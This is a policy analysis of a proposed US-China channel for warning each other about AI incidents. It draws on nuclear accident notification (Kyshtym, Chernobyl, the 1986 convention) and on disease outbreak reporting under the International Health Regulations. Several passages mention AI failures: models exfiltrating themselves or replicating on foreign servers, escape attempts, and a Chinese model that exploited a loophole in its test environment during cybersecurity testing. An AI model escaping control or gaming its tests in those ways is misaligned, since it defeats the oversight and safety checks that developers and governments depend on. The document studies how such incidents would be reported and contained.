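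Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They reply, in the proposal's most contestable claim, that neither government has an incentive to make the channel conditional on broader negotiations if both see themselves as benefiting. The best safeguard is therefore for both governments to perceive roughly the same level of risk. They see signs of this in the Trump administration's change of approach after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and in Xi's calls for emergency response systems.

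Equal fear does mean that carrying out such a threat would hurt the side that made it. If China refused to join unless Washington relaxed its limits on chip exports, and Washington held firm, China would lose the channel too. But a threat that hurts both sides can still work if one of them is more willing to go without the channel. Events in September fit the claim fairly well. Bessent kept chip controls out of the proposal he put to Chinese officials, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), and Beijing agreed to the channel within a week. But other parts of the summit package may have helped secure that agreement. The claim also covers only setting up the channel. A government could join for its own benefit and later threaten to stop answering, once its rival relied on the channel.

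A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would put notification inside a standing forum. The forum is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, through which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. With companies taking part, the dialogue would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could suit near misses, because their lessons aren't urgent. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

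### A shorter list

When Bessent first described the talks publicly in May, he gave them a much narrower aim than addressing loss of control. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Non-state actors are people and groups independent of any government, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. In late August he was still describing guardrails with the same aim.

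Misuse by such groups is easier to report than an accident. A government that tells its rival about a gang using AI to attack power stations admits much less fault than one that reports its own laboratory has lost a model. It also reveals less about its technology, because it can describe the attackers instead. Xiao considers this the most promising area for early cooperation and puts malfunctions of advanced models second. He sees cyberattacks and biological misuse as the logical starting points. Unofficial talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have already led to a Brookings report this year on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

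Bessent's wording is not entirely neutral, though. American companies can try to keep the weights of their best models from criminals, but most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. In *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (The News International, 2026), Bessent attributes the alert system to Beijing's sudden realisation that open-source AI is more dangerous than it had thought. Chinese officials could reasonably take this as criticism of their whole AI strategy. A duty to report whenever a powerful model reached non-state actors would cover almost every major Chinese release and few American ones. A duty to report specific plots or attacks would treat the two countries more equally.

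In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for keeping the dispute over open-source models out of the talks, because China would see pressure over those models as an indirect way to hold back its AI industry. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare methods for dealing with a few risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Their initial list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

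MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this with two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could define red lines and create a mechanism for managing crises. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans premature because neither government trusts the other enough. They give urgent warnings only a small place in their own plan, suggesting that the two sides might "perhaps" commit to contacting each other between meetings when something extraordinary happens. By September the governments had already gone further.

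MacCarthy and Schonander take the phrase "AI safety in parallel" from Sheehan, who thinks each country will act on AI safety mainly for its own reasons. He thinks talks can still help by letting the two sides share limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect them. As a rule of thumb, he says that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. An article in China-US Focus takes much the same position. It calls strategic trust unrealistic and recommends limited exchanges on less sensitive matters, including AI system failures and accidents.

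Applying Sheehan's rule requires some idea of which information is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety research that rivals might work on together. For each area, they asked whether the work would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to cause harm.

| Area | Example | Main concerns | Suitability |
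|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner could plant a hidden flaw | Better |
| Protocols | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | States may push standards that favour their own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner could misuse or tamper with it | Worse |
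| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability together | Methods that draw out dangerous abilities can also improve a rival's models | Worse |

These results pose a problem for some advocates of a modest dialogue, who would begin with evaluations. Sheehan thinks that methods of testing for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things to share, and a Carnegie Endowment (2026) article makes them the starting point. Sheehan recognises the danger and would settle for broader discussion of testing if technical exchanges proved too risky. The results also complicate the Center for American Progress's proposal that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. The think tank argues that such techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage, but training models on people's ratings of their answers, one of the best-known safety methods, also made the models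 more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues studied planned research, so their ranking does not carry over directly to an emergency message. But their advice on incident standards does apply, which is to settle in advance what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and which information should go to whom. Two governments can do that without revealing anything about their models.

The same tests apply to the parts of a warning. Server addresses pass easily, but a full account of an escape does not. The exact questions that led a model to explain how to make a pathogen would help anyone trying to repeat the result. A cautious government could therefore report most kinds of failure if it chose the details well. A biological discovery is the hardest to report this way, because the sensitive detail may be most of what there is to report.

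### Silence and leverage

Some Americans doubt that China would report a serious accident at all. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, two analysts describe a loose safety culture, a record of mishandled crises and "state-induced disaster amnesia", which the authorities use to avoid a public backlash. They compare China's susceptibility to an AI catastrophe with the Soviet Union's to a nuclear one. They were explaining why an accident might happen, but the same habits would delay a warning to Washington, for example if a local official hid the accident from Beijing.

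The argument also applies to the United States, which weakens it as a claim about China. Australia, an American ally, did not learn of OpenAI's Medicare intrusion for about three months. The company was responsible for that delay, not the US government, but a rival would have been no better informed. The United States also has more to lose from describing its accidents because it leads in AI.

American diplomats complain more often that China manipulates dialogue for political gain, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. They cite its decision to end climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* predict that Beijing will use AI talks as cover for objecting to export controls. The 2024 Geneva meeting gives them some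 support. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment article that recommends talks on testing.

This suspicion is common even among people who favour cooperation. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials come only to trade safety measures for chips. McGuire wants tighter export controls to keep the United States' lead as large as possible, but he says this need not prevent cooperation on AI safety. These Americans differ mostly in how much they expect from the talks.

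Chinese critics suspect that American warnings about AI are a way to hold China back. In late August, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as China's conditions for the September talks. CCTV attacked Anthropic and demanded a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". It also asked why China should restrict its models and disclose risks before Washington had investigated its own companies. The Center for American Progress replied that the United States was already meeting most of the second demand, since state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028.

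The demand for a distinction could help fill the largest gap in the September agreement, which has no threshold for reporting. It would also give Beijing and Washington an excuse to keep quiet about an embarrassing escape, because either could classify it as a commercial matter.

Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to "speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". IAPS relies on rivals perceiving the risk equally, and Xu's remark is direct evidence against that. But the remark may be becoming outdated. Thorbecke notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, exploited a loophole in its test environment during cybersecurity testing.

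Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are also generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior partner. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century left officials afraid of deals that could keep China in second place. Some Chinese commentators also worry that exchanging safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese technology.

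Americans have given these critics plenty to cite. Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in a September essay that also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials have defended the renewed talks by arguing that they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument is sensible in Washington, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it a good reason to put as little as possible into any warning.

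Safety findings can also be used to hurt a competitor's business. China's national vulnerability database publicly reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Whether or not the finding was correct, an American company would now have reason to fear that details it gave Washington for a private warning to Beijing could end up in a public notice against its products.

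The sceptics have shown that both governments have motives to stay silent or to bargain, but not that these motives always outweigh the reasons to report. A government whose escaped model is spreading through foreign servers may need its rival's help within hours, which leaves little time to negotiate over chips.

### Where the views part

No government or think tank has published a list of decisions on whether to report each kind of failure, so these entries are extrapolations from each group's reasons.

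| Failure | Fear of losing control | Shorter list | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | Warn at once | Warn if criminals could get the weights | Hide it if no copy has gone abroad |
| Autonomous replication | Warn at once | Warn, with few details | Warn once the rival has noticed |
| Biological uplift discovery | Warn, since an epidemic could reach both countries | Describe the danger and leave out the method | Keep a finding that has military value |
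| Cyber spillover | Warn if the agent has escaped human direction | Warn if it threatens critical infrastructure | Let the rival blame criminals |
| Military malfunction | Use defence channels | Leave it out | Respond only if it suits the wider dispute |

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

Whether a rival would find out anyway depends on the kind of failure. People who fear loss of control tend to imagine failures that spread across borders, which a government could hide only briefly. Sceptics tend to imagine an accident inside a closed laboratory, which is easier to hide. Both could be right about their own example. Thorbecke thinks each country can see very little of the risks in what the other is building, which suggests that many accidents would stay hidden.

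**Would a country be punished for reporting a failure?** IAPS hopes that a voluntary exchange of technical facts will avoid assigning blame. Xiao is less confident that a well-designed channel is enough, and asks both governments not to impose new sanctions immediately before a dialogue. Over the summer, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies in a dispute over copying American models. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an AI escape would have to consider whether the admission might be used to justify more sanctions.

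Supporters of the shorter list think careful drafting can mostly keep a warning from giving the rival useful information. Chinese critics suspect that the reporting is meant to obtain their technology, and American officials have a lead to protect. The risk probably depends more on the kind of failure than on the country, because a server address loses its value within days, while a method for making a pathogen stays useful for years.

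**Would the rival believe the warning and answer it?** Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks the channel can work without strategic trust because it rests on vulnerabilities that both countries share. He wants named contacts and an agreed classification of incidents, so that officials can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but asks whether the two governments will use it effectively. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models and authorise action. An official who receives a list of infected servers, for example, needs the authority to have them disconnected within hours.

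## Would the rival find out anyway? Nuclear accidents

People who expect governments to warn their rivals often assume that governments report what they cannot hide. Nuclear accidents test this assumption well because fallout drifts across borders, where foreign instruments can measure it. For each of five accidents, the table shows how long it took for someone abroad to notice and for the government to admit it.

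| Accident | Noticed abroad | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Waste explosion near Kyshtym, 29 September 1957 | 8 months | Almost 32 years |
| Chernobyl reactor, 26 April 1986 | About 55 hours | About 68 hours |
| Fukushima Daiichi reactors, 11 March 2011 | Same day | Same day |
| Ruthenium-106 release, probably in the southern Urals, late September 2017 | About a week | Never |
| Nyonoksa missile test site, 8 August 2019 | Same day | Same day for the explosion, two days for its radioactive source |

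Four of the five accidents probably happened in the Soviet Union or Russia, so they are weak evidence of what an American government would do. The list also cannot include accidents that nobody discovered, so it makes governments look more open than they are.

### Kyshtym

Mayak, a secret complex near Kyshtym in the southern Urals, made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs. In 1957 the cooling of a tank of liquid waste failed and nobody noticed. The waste heated up to about 350 °C and exploded, bursting a 160-ton concrete cover. Officials cleared more than 20 villages and made farmers slaughter their livestock without explanation, according to Thomas Rabl's account for the Environment & Society Portal. The regional press took the strange colours in the sky for polar lights. Soviet officials later described a trail of contamination about 105 km long. It lay well inside the country, so no foreign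 government had crop damage to complain about.

The CIA heard of an accident within eight months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes several of the CIA's early reports. The oldest, dated 23 May 1958, records talk among Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair of an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring. Most people thought it had killed several score. A March 1959 report placed an accident at nearby Kasli in the winter of 1957 and described food shops closing in a neighbouring city. A third informant knew of an explosion at Kyshtym in March 1958 but could not tell whether it was nuclear or chemical.

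Rabl writes that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the disaster. The released reports are much vaguer and give conflicting dates and causes. The CIA may have known more than these reports show, since it withheld 15 other documents in 1977, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. But in December 1976, after the exiled Soviet biochemist Zhores Medvedev had published an account of the disaster, the agency looked for the waste site near a town on the wrong side of the Urals and found nothing.

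By then the CIA had its own reason to keep quiet. In October 1978 its advisers on nuclear intelligence suggested publishing an unclassified account. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a CIA memorandum to the agency's director, recommended against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and radioactive waste, and the agency could "get caught in the middle". The memorandum shows this motive only for 1978. Rabl thinks the CIA also wanted to shield the young American nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. That is plausible, but in 1958 the need to protect informants would have been reason enough for silence.

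American experts also doubted that the accident was possible. The memorandum called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", and in January 1978 the Energy Department told a congressional committee chairman that its safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident of that kind. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, by Soran and Stillman at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, still used the word "alleged" almost 25 years after the disaster. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes an American judgement that a series of minor incidents "embellished by rumor" was more likely. Soviet archives later proved that Medvedev was much closer to the truth.

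During a visit to the Soviet Union in 1978, American officials on a nuclear safety delegation raised the reports several times and showed their hosts an article from *The New York Times*. The hosts said they knew nothing of such incidents and dealt only with peaceful power plants. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989. The state news agency Tass said the accident had stayed secret because it happened at a military plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

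In the inequality, *d*, the chance of discovery, was high, but *P*, the penalty for having hidden the accident, was close to zero. The rival had only rumours, doubted the worst of them and had little wish to publicise the rest. A government that expects its rival to find out in this way has hardly any reason to confess.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded shortly before 1:30 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, first received false information. The Energy Ministry's first report, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), stated that firefighters had put the fire out by 3:30 a.m., that the core was being cooled, and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city. The leaders learned how serious the accident was only after senior officials had flown to the site. So for much of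 the first day, the Soviet government could not have sent an accurate warning even if it had wanted to.

The cloud reached Sweden on 27 April, and several automatic stations recorded a rise in radiation. Sweden had built these stations around 1960 to track fallout from bomb tests, but apparently nobody acted on the readings until the next day. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) and a Kyiv Post interview with a Swedish meteorologist allow a fairly exact timeline for 28 April, in Swedish time:

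- Shortly before 7:00, reports of radioactivity began at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. Monitors at the gate sounded the alarm when employees who had crossed open ground walked through.
- At about 10:00 the radiation institute heard of the alarm. The plant's managers suspected a leak of their own and sent about 800 people away, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*.
- After 10:30 a research centre 200 km down the coast reported raised levels too, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had the same problem.
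- At 12:15 Sweden's defence research institute, which ran air filters to check compliance with nuclear test bans, learned of the supposed leak. It analysed a fresh filter from Stockholm, and the mix of radioactive elements proved that a reactor had had an accident somewhere.
- By about 13:00 wind data had ruled out every Swedish reactor and pointed to five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

The Swedes took about six hours to go from an unexplained alarm to a short list. They could do this because they already had instruments built for another purpose, and because fallout carries physical evidence of what produced it.

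When the Scandinavian governments demanded an explanation, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9 p.m. in Moscow, a television newscaster read a four-sentence statement confirming that an accident had damaged a reactor. The statement did not include the date, radiation levels or any advice for people downwind.

The Politburo had met that day, and a translated record, the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), contains the best direct evidence that governments report what they cannot hide. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, told his colleagues that the Americans would "notice the fact of the explosion" and the spreading cloud "anyway". But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and several others had already called for a quick statement before Dobrynin spoke. The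 record doesn't give the time of the meeting, so it is unclear whether anyone there knew about the Swedish alarm. They did know that the cloud was travelling, because Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov said it had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before.

Nobody at the meeting proposed warning Sweden or any other Western country. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested giving special information to "our friends", meaning allies that bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first, and they settled on an announcement to the press. Fear of discovery may have helped persuade the Soviet leaders to admit the accident publicly, but it did not lead them to notify Western governments.

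The delay hurt the Soviet Union mainly by damaging its credibility. American intelligence agencies dismissed its figure of two deaths as "preposterous", although two was the correct number for the first day. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs at the White House, called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco". He advised against exploiting it too openly, because that might corner Gorbachev, but he thought the United States could "capitalize on this indirectly". At a later Politburo session, Gorbachev insisted on informing the West.

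### The Early Notification Convention

Within five months, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They did so in Vienna on 26 September 1986, at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway bound themselves by signing on the first day, and it took effect on 27 October. The Soviet Union ratified it that December, China in 1987 and the United States in 1988. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

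The duty works in steps, which the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out in full:

1. Article 1 defines the trigger. The accident must involve a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste facility or another listed activity. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, and must be large enough that it could matter for safety in another state.
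2. The source state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release may physically affect. This first message covers what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where.
3. It must then promptly send whatever it knows that would help those states limit the harm. Article 5 lists the contents, such as the known or assumed cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, local measurements and the likely course of events. Updates follow at intervals.
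4. The IAEA passes the first message on to other governments and supplies the details to any that ask.
5. An affected state may ask for more, and the source state must answer promptly as far as is reasonably practicable.

Each government must also name a contact point available at all hours. The first message has no deadline in hours, and a government may send details in confidence.

The duty was acceptable to rivals partly because any country with reactors might one day be the source of fallout or lie downwind of another country's. It therefore passes the role-swap test better than most. The messages also reveal little. A downwind state needs to know what is in the cloud and where it is heading, and it could measure much of that itself within days. The convention requires information about the cause only so far as it affects what crosses the border, which keeps *V*, the value of what the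 message reveals, low even if the reactor's design is secret.

The negotiators left the hardest cases, nuclear weapons and weapon tests, off the list in Article 1, though the article covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including naval and other military reactors. Article 3 lets governments report accidents involving weapons or tests. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to do so, and the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) confirmed in a note that November that China would give notice "on a voluntary basis". The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow already covered weapons accidents.

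Some countries joined the convention despite objecting to parts of it. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the Dutch government's Treaty Database record of reservations, includes India's complaint about "serious and inherent defects", because the duty to report favoured states with nuclear weapons. India ratified anyway, relying on the five powers' promises. Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted governments to report every accident, including those whose effects stayed within their own borders. The Soviet Union and China refused to be bound by the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, so the convention has no means of enforcement against either.

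Italy and Saudi Arabia had found a large gap in the convention. A waste tank like the one at Mayak clearly falls within Article 1, and its military purpose would not exempt it. But if the fallout was never likely to cross the border in dangerous amounts, the convention would not have obliged the Soviet Union to report the Kyshtym explosion to anyone.

### Fukushima, ruthenium and Nyonoksa

Japan's first notification after the Fukushima accident is the convention's clearest success, although Japan could hardly have kept the accident secret. An earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power station on 11 March 2011, and Japan informed the IAEA the same day. The whole world knew about the earthquake, and television cameras filmed an explosion at the plant the next afternoon. Later communication went less well, and the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to press for faster and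 fuller information. In early April the plant's operator began releasing more than 10,000 tonnes of weakly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. Japan had little to hide from its neighbours by then, but the government was struggling to get facts from the company that ran the plant.

The ruthenium case is the strongest evidence against the idea that detection forces disclosure. In early October 2017, stations across Europe began to pick up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that reactors produce. Masson and colleagues (2019) gathered more than 1,300 measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* and used the spread of the cloud to trace its source to the southern Urals. The chemistry suggested that the material came from a late stage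 in reprocessing fuel that had left a reactor only about two years before. Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion, reprocesses fuel in that region.

Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that any of its plants had had an accident. In November the Russian weather service published readings from Argayash, a settlement near Mayak, that were almost 1,000 times higher than the previous month's. Russian officials still denied a release and suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, but Masson and colleagues rejected that explanation. Managers at a plant may have hidden the release from Moscow, but the government kept denying it after the foreign measurements were public.

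Russia could do so because the concentrations in Europe, though unusual, were harmless. No government had to evacuate a town or destroy a harvest, so none had a strong reason to penalize it. Russia could also argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance for another State" and so fell below the threshold in Article 1. It could still have reported the release voluntarily under Article 3.

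Secrecy was more understandable after the explosion on 8 August 2019 at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on the White Sea. Russia's Defence Ministry announced that a rocket engine had blown up and that radiation was normal. Officials in nearby Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation the same day, then removed the notice from their website. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that five of its employees had died in an accident involving a radioactive power source. American officials concluded that the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Any release that reached other countries was tiny, so the convention's duty to notify probably did not apply.

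Over the next few days, several Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data. Russia replied that sharing the data was voluntary. Sweden's instruments had been useful in 1986 partly because they were in Sweden, where the Soviet government could not switch them off.

The claim that governments report what they cannot hide therefore holds only when the evidence identifies the source well enough to make a denial embarrassing, and the harm abroad is serious enough for other governments to care. Chernobyl met both conditions, the ruthenium release met only the first, and Kyshtym met neither.

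### How far an AI failure resembles fallout

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Most of the doubts it reports are about whether an inspectorate like the IAEA could work for AI. Critics point out that software is intangible and hard to detect, that private companies lead the research, that the technology changes quickly, and that governments do not agree about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive. The differences that critics list also affect whether a rival would discover an AI accident.

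Some AI failures cross borders. A replicating model or an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital leaves evidence on the receiving state's territory, as Chernobyl's fallout did in Sweden. An escape attempt that engineers stop inside a laboratory is more like Kyshtym, except that it leaves no empty villages for travellers to see and talk about.

Even when the effects of an AI failure reach another country, they are harder to trace than fallout. Any suitable detector can pick up fallout, and its composition and the wind help narrow down its source. An intrusion by an AI agent can look like ordinary crime, and the agent may be working through rented computers in a third country. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the air filter in Stockholm, although security companies watch for unusual traffic and outsiders might learn to recognise some escaped models. One of the works Hatz reviews notes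 that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Measurement also matters for the threshold. Radiation has agreed units, so two governments can agree on the size of a dose even if they disagree about whether it is significant. They have no such scale for an AI system's loss of control. A government that wanted to stay silent could decide that a copied model sitting idle on a foreign server was not significant, and its rival would have no measurement to contradict it.

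Private ownership makes a government slower to learn the facts about a failure in its own country. Even state-run Soviet ministries misled the Politburo for most of a day after Chernobyl, and the Japanese government had trouble getting information from a regulated utility during the Fukushima accident. An AI company has lawyers and investors to consider before it calls anyone, and the failure may spread much faster than the Chernobyl cloud, which took more than a day to reach Sweden.

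An AI warning could still copy the limited content of the nuclear one. Details that help the receiving state reduce harm on its own territory, such as the addresses of infected servers, are fairly close to what Article 5 requires. Article 1 would work less well, because the duty to warn would begin only when serious effects had crossed a border or might do so. That would cover a model replicating on foreign servers, but it would miss most escape attempts that engineers stopped in the laboratory. A government could also easily argue that it did not cover a finding about pathogens that nobody had yet misused.

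## Is the country that speaks up punished? Disease outbreaks

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work. Outbreaks are a better test of *S*, the punishment for speaking up, than the nuclear accidents, which mainly tested whether a government could hide what had happened. Governments have reported hundreds of outbreaks, and other countries have often responded with restrictions.

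Governments have worked on this problem since 1851, when the first international sanitary conference met to discuss cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the resulting bargain, in which a country with an outbreak gives early notice and the others limit measures that harm trade. Under rules the World Health Organization (WHO) issued in 1951, governments had 24 hours to report cholera, plague or yellow fever. WHO could not enforce the rules, and governments often did not report outbreaks because they feared unwarranted restrictions, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*.

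### The International Health Regulations

The current version of the bargain is the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. They took effect in June 2007 and cover 196 countries. The short list of diseases gave way to a general test, set out in Annex 2:

1. A government must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype.
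2. For some other diseases, such as cholera and Ebola, and for any other event of possible international concern, it asks four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
3. If the answer to any two is yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.
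4. It must then keep sending details, such as laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths.

Under the last question, the prospect of punishment counts as a reason to report, although it usually discourages reporting. Proposals for escalating AI incidents already borrow from this test.

Under WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the 24 hours begin with the assessment, not with the first patient. National officials should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government that uses all its time can take three days to report an outbreak after the news reaches the capital. Politics can influence this stage. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the office that contacts WHO to get approval from the health department first, even for a disease on the list that Britain must always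 report.

The larger change in 2005 concerned governments that stay silent. WHO previously needed a country's consent to alert others. It may now act on unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors' messages. It first asks the government concerned, which has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If that government will not cooperate and the risk is large enough to justify it, WHO may tell other countries what it knows. Governments must also tell WHO within 24 hours about dangers they detect abroad, for example through an infected traveller.

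Article 43 limits retaliation. A country may go further than WHO advises only if its measures have a scientific basis and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. If it blocks travellers or goods, it must notify WHO within 48 hours and explain why. WHO can then ask it to reconsider, but the country faces no penalty if it refuses. WHO has more power over a government that hides an outbreak, because it can expose that government.

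### The rules after COVID-19

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024 to create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and to strengthen commitments to help poorer countries get vaccines and other medical products. The amended text, as published by the Council of the EU, keeps Annex 2 and the 24-hour rule. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them in July, calling them a threat to American sovereignty.

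The United States then left WHO on 22 January 2026, as Health Policy Watch reported. It is unclear whether leaving also ended its duty to report outbreaks under the 2005 text. California, Illinois, New York State and New York City have since joined WHO's outbreak alert network on their own, so WHO might hear of an American outbreak from a state before the federal government reports it. One of the two governments in the new AI channel has therefore left the world's most developed system for reporting dangerous incidents. This is a bad sign for the channel, though the United States objected mainly to WHO itself, and the AI agreement has no such body.

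The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would do more to reward disclosure. Under an annex still being negotiated, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing what a country must do once it detects a pathogen.

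### Four outbreaks

| Outbreak | First known case or sample | First report to WHO | Delay | Reaction abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, China | 16 November 2002 | 11 February 2003 | 87 days | WHO advised against travel to parts of China |
| H1N1 influenza, Mexico | Early March 2009 | 12 April 2009 | About 5 weeks | A quarter of governments restricted pork imports from affected countries |
| COVID-19, China | Early December 2019 | 3 January 2020 | About 4 weeks | Every government adopted border measures |
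| Omicron variant, South Africa | 9 November 2021 | 24 November 2021 | 15 days | Britain and others banned travel within two days |

The delays include time when nobody knew what was happening, so they do not measure dishonesty. SARS is the clearest case of concealment. According to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), WHO's monitoring network picked up signs of an outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. WHO asked the Chinese government for more information, and the government dismissed the request. After Hong Kong newspapers reported a strange pneumonia, WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, and the government confirmed an outbreak but said it was under control. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, after hospital staff had fallen ill in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi.

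Chinese rules treated an unannounced outbreak as a state secret, and officials had domestic reasons to avoid alarm, so fear of foreign restrictions was probably not China's main reason for silence about SARS. Concealment didn't prevent restrictions. In April WHO advised travellers to avoid Guangdong province and Hong Kong, and Chinese leaders dismissed their health minister and the mayor of Beijing. SARS reached 29 countries and cost the world economy an estimated $30–100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

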